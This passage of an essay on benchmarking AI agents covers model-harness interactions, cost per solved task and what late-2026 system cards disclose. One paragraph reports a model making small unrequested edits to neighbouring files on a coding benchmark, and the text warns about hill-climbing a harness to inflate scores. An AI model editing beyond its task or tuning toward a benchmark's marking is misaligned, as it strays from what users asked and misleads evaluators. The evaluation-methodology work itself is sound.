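| Model B | 75% | 85% | 10 |

Averaged over both harnesses, the models score almost the same, with A at 81% and B at 80%. Averaged over both models, the provider harness adds 6 points. B gains 8 points more from it than A does, an interaction large enough to reverse the ranking. If the tester had run only A in the standard harness and B in its provider's, B would have appeared 5 points better, and the tester could not have separated the effect of the model from that of the harness.

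Zhang and colleagues recommend publishing the variance between harnesses, the variance between models, the ratio of the two and the number of reversals. They add a measure of the interaction called partial eta squared:

η² = SS(interaction) / (SS(interaction) + SS(error))

SS is a sum of squared differences. Suppose each pairing runs three times, with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs. Each of the four averages in the grid differs by 2 points from what the model's and harness's own averages predict, so SS(interaction) is 3 × 4 × 2² = 48. Each of the four pairings has two degrees of freedom for error, so SS(error) is 4 × 2 × 2² = 32, and η² is 48/80 = 0.6.

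The error term in that figure covers only variation between reruns, so a new set of tasks could still give a different result. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the measure tends to be too high in small grids.

Four pairings can't establish how much harnesses matter in general, because the tester chooses which two harnesses to compare. Researchers have no agreed measure of how different two harnesses are. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure may not prevent a company from choosing the harness that makes its model look best. They also propose using the logs to measure how often an agent recovers from an error, how long a correction takes to reach it, and how much relevant material stays in its context. These measures could help explain an interaction between model and harness, but Zhang and colleagues did not calculate them for their own grid.

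### Accuracy and cost together

*AI Agents That Matter* (2024) argues that testers must control for cost, because otherwise researchers will build extremely expensive agents just to top a leaderboard. It recommends plotting accuracy against cost to find the Pareto frontier, the set of agents that no other agent beats on one measure without doing worse on the other.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) refines this by taking into account that users can divide tasks between agents at random. If one agent solves 60% of tasks at $1 per task and another solves 80% at $4, sending half the tasks to each solves 70% at an average of $2.50. A third agent that solves 70% at $3 is therefore a poor choice, although neither of the other two is both cheaper and more accurate.

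Reporting cost can change how readers judge a harness. When Zhang and colleagues moved GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 from their minimal harness to their full one, both models solved more tasks, but the cost per solved task fell by 42% for GPT-5.4 and rose by 37% for GLM-5.1. From the scores alone, the full harness would look equally worthwhile for both models.

Testers should publish token counts as well as dollar costs, because prices change. Vonk (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* that Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5.1, and cut this to $8 and $40 for the next version. With the token counts, readers can recalculate the cost of an old result at the new prices.

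### Unfair harnesses, tuning, secrets and expense

A standard harness may suit some models better than others. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, citing a harness that was tuned around one model and scored lower with another. They argue that testers can still use a standard harness if they disclose it and limit their claims to results obtained with it. Testing with a second standard harness of a different design would help more. If the models rank the same in both, readers have some reason to expect the same ranking in a third.

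Provider harnesses create a different problem. Epoch AI warns that customising the harness for each model risks "hill-climbing", or adjusting it repeatedly until the score rises. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes an easy opportunity to do this on FrontierCode, a programming benchmark that fails any change to a file outside the requested task. At higher effort, Fable 5.1 sometimes made small unrequested additions, such as a comment in a neighbouring file, and its score fell. Anthropic found that telling the model to be brief reduced these edits, but reported the scores without that instruction.

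That was the right choice for comparing models, since the others had no such instruction. But a customer could easily add it, so a second score with the instruction would also have been useful if Anthropic had labelled it clearly. Chollet's rule for ARC-AGI-3 allows only general settings that any customer can switch on, so it would exclude an instruction written for the benchmark's marking scheme.

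A Harness Card doesn't need to include source code, which companies may want to protect as a trade secret. Gundlach and colleagues also give a security reason for secrecy. If a stolen harness works well with any model, it could make many models more capable at once, and the software behind Claude Code leaked by accident in March. Without releasing the code, a company can publish the tools, limits and retry rules, let an outside auditor inspect the rest, and give a hash of the harness so readers can tell whether two tests used the same version. Outsiders still couldn't reproduce the result, which is a good reason to trust it less than one from an open harness.

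The cost of a full grid varies widely. Zhang's nine pairings cost $215.79 in total, but they used only 100 tasks and fairly cheap models. *EarlyEval* (2026) estimates that one full run of SWE-bench Verified with a leading model costs several hundred dollars. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives an average cost of $26.54 per task on the firm's Intelligence Index. At that price, four pairings with 100 tasks each would cost about $10,600.

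*EarlyEval* reduces the cost of testing an agent by predicting whether it will succeed and stopping the run once confidence in the prediction is high enough. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replays old results to see when part of a benchmark is enough to choose between two agents. It warns that a shortened test can save money but cover the wrong kinds of task. Early stopping seems riskiest with a new harness, which may recover from mistakes that led to failure in the runs used to train the predictor. A cheaper plan is to run every model in one standard harness and add a second harness only for models whose ranking matters to a decision.

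### What the late-2026 releases disclosed

Anthropic's system card, published in September, discloses a good deal about how its scores were produced. It states that, unless otherwise noted, Fable 5.1 ran at maximum effort and each score is an average of five trials. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, the card names Claude Code as the harness and gives the number of trials and the standard error. It also states that GPT-5.6 Sol's lower score comes from a public leaderboard, where the model ran in OpenAI's Codex, so readers can tell that they are comparing two products. An appendix lists the websites that Anthropic blocked for Humanity's Last Exam.

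The section on SWE-bench is less informative because it gives three scores without identifying the harness used. The summary table compares Fable 5.1's 81.2% on SWE-bench Pro with Sol's 64.6%, and its figures for competitors come from their developers or public leaderboards. Changing the harness moved Opus 4.5's score on the same benchmark by 9.5 points, so some of this 16.6-point gap could come from a difference in harnesses.

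The card also shows why scores with and without tools should come from the same document. On Humanity's Last Exam, it reports that Fable 5 scored 57.8% without tools and 63.8% with them, a gain of 6.0 points. If an older figure of 59.0% is used for the score without tools, the gain appears to be 4.8 points.

Anthropic's November table for Fable 5.2 is easier to misread. Vonk points out that seven of its 14 rows have no score for GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Carbon. The cybersecurity and biology scores listed under Fable are those of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The Mythos scores are therefore reasonable evidence of what the model can do, but an ordinary customer can't buy that performance.

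OpenAI opens its announcement of GPT-6 Astra with the model's 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 and doesn't name the harness there, whereas ARC Prize publishes two labelled scores. The announcement is clearer about time. It reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task and Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes.

OpenAI updated the Codex harness at the same time, and reports that the new model and new harness together finish tasks on another benchmark 1.9 times as fast as Sol did in the old harness. This compares only two of the four possible pairings of model and harness. Running Sol in the updated Codex would have shown how much of the improvement customers could get without changing models.

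Independent testers disclosed some conditions that developers' tables often omit. Artificial Analysis labels its Fable 5.2 result "Max, Default Fallback", which gives the effort level and what happens when a safety filter intervenes. The fallback matters because some prompts meant for Fable 5 went to the weaker Opus 4.8, and testers couldn't readily tell which model had answered, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. The firm also reports 44.1 minutes per task and 275 million output tokens for the whole index.

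Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page states that it uses 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and that Epoch upgraded its harness significantly in February 2026. The missing tasks make little difference, since a model that scores 80% on the 484 would score between 77.4% and 80.6% on all 500. The harness upgrade could matter much more, so higher scores after the upgrade may not reflect progress in the models.

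In its summary of tests on Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) discloses that it worked under an unpaid agreement with the developer, Anthropic, which could review and edit the text before METR approved it. The conclusions rest partly on information from Anthropic and concern a snapshot that METR calls "Model 3 Early". A Harness Card has no place for these details, but readers need them to judge how independent the test was and whether its results apply to the released model.

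### A report on models A and B

Suppose an independent tester repeats the comparison of A and B on 1,000 new office tasks and gets the same percentages as before. A short report could give the conditions like this:

The tester paid for all the runs, and neither developer saw the tasks or edited the results. Each pairing attempted every task once, at high effort, through the model developer's own interface. In the runs without tools, the prompt contained the necessary files. In both harnesses, the models had a spreadsheet reader, a calculator and a test email account, but no web access. The limits were 50 steps and $2 per task. Crashes and refusals counted as failures, and no other model answered in place of A or B. The standard harness keeps the full history. The one from B's developer also preserves the model's reasoning and summarises older steps. The results include cards for both harnesses,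 with version numbers.

| Setup | Model A | Model B | Claim that the scores support |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 50% (±3.1), $0.03 per task | 60% (±3.0), $0.03 | B gets more right unaided, by 10 points (±4.3) |
| Standard harness | 80% (±2.5), $0.40 | 75% (±2.7), $0.30 | A completes more in this harness, by 5 points (±3.7) |
| B's provider harness | 82% (±2.4), $0.55 | 85% (±2.2), $0.68 | No clear leader: B is ahead by 3 points (±3.3) |

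The margins are 95% intervals. The margins for the gaps are calculated as if the two models' results were independent, which probably makes them too wide, because both models attempted the same tasks. B gains 8 points more (±4.9) than A from the harness made by B's provider, so the report can claim that this harness suits B better. On tasks like these, A can reach at least about 82% and B at least about 85%. A might do better in its own developer's harness, which the tester did not try.

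These costs cover only the use of the models, but a firm can use them to decide how much accuracy to pay for. Switching from B to A in the standard harness costs $0.10 more per task and gets 5 more tasks in every 100 right, which is $2 for each extra success. Switching from there to B in its provider's harness costs $5.60 for each extra success. If fixing a wrong result costs the firm $1, the cheapest choice is B without tools, provided that putting the files into the prompt costs almost nothing. If fixing a wrong result costs $4, the cheapest choice is A in the standard harness, and if it costs $10, the cheapest is B in its provider's harness.
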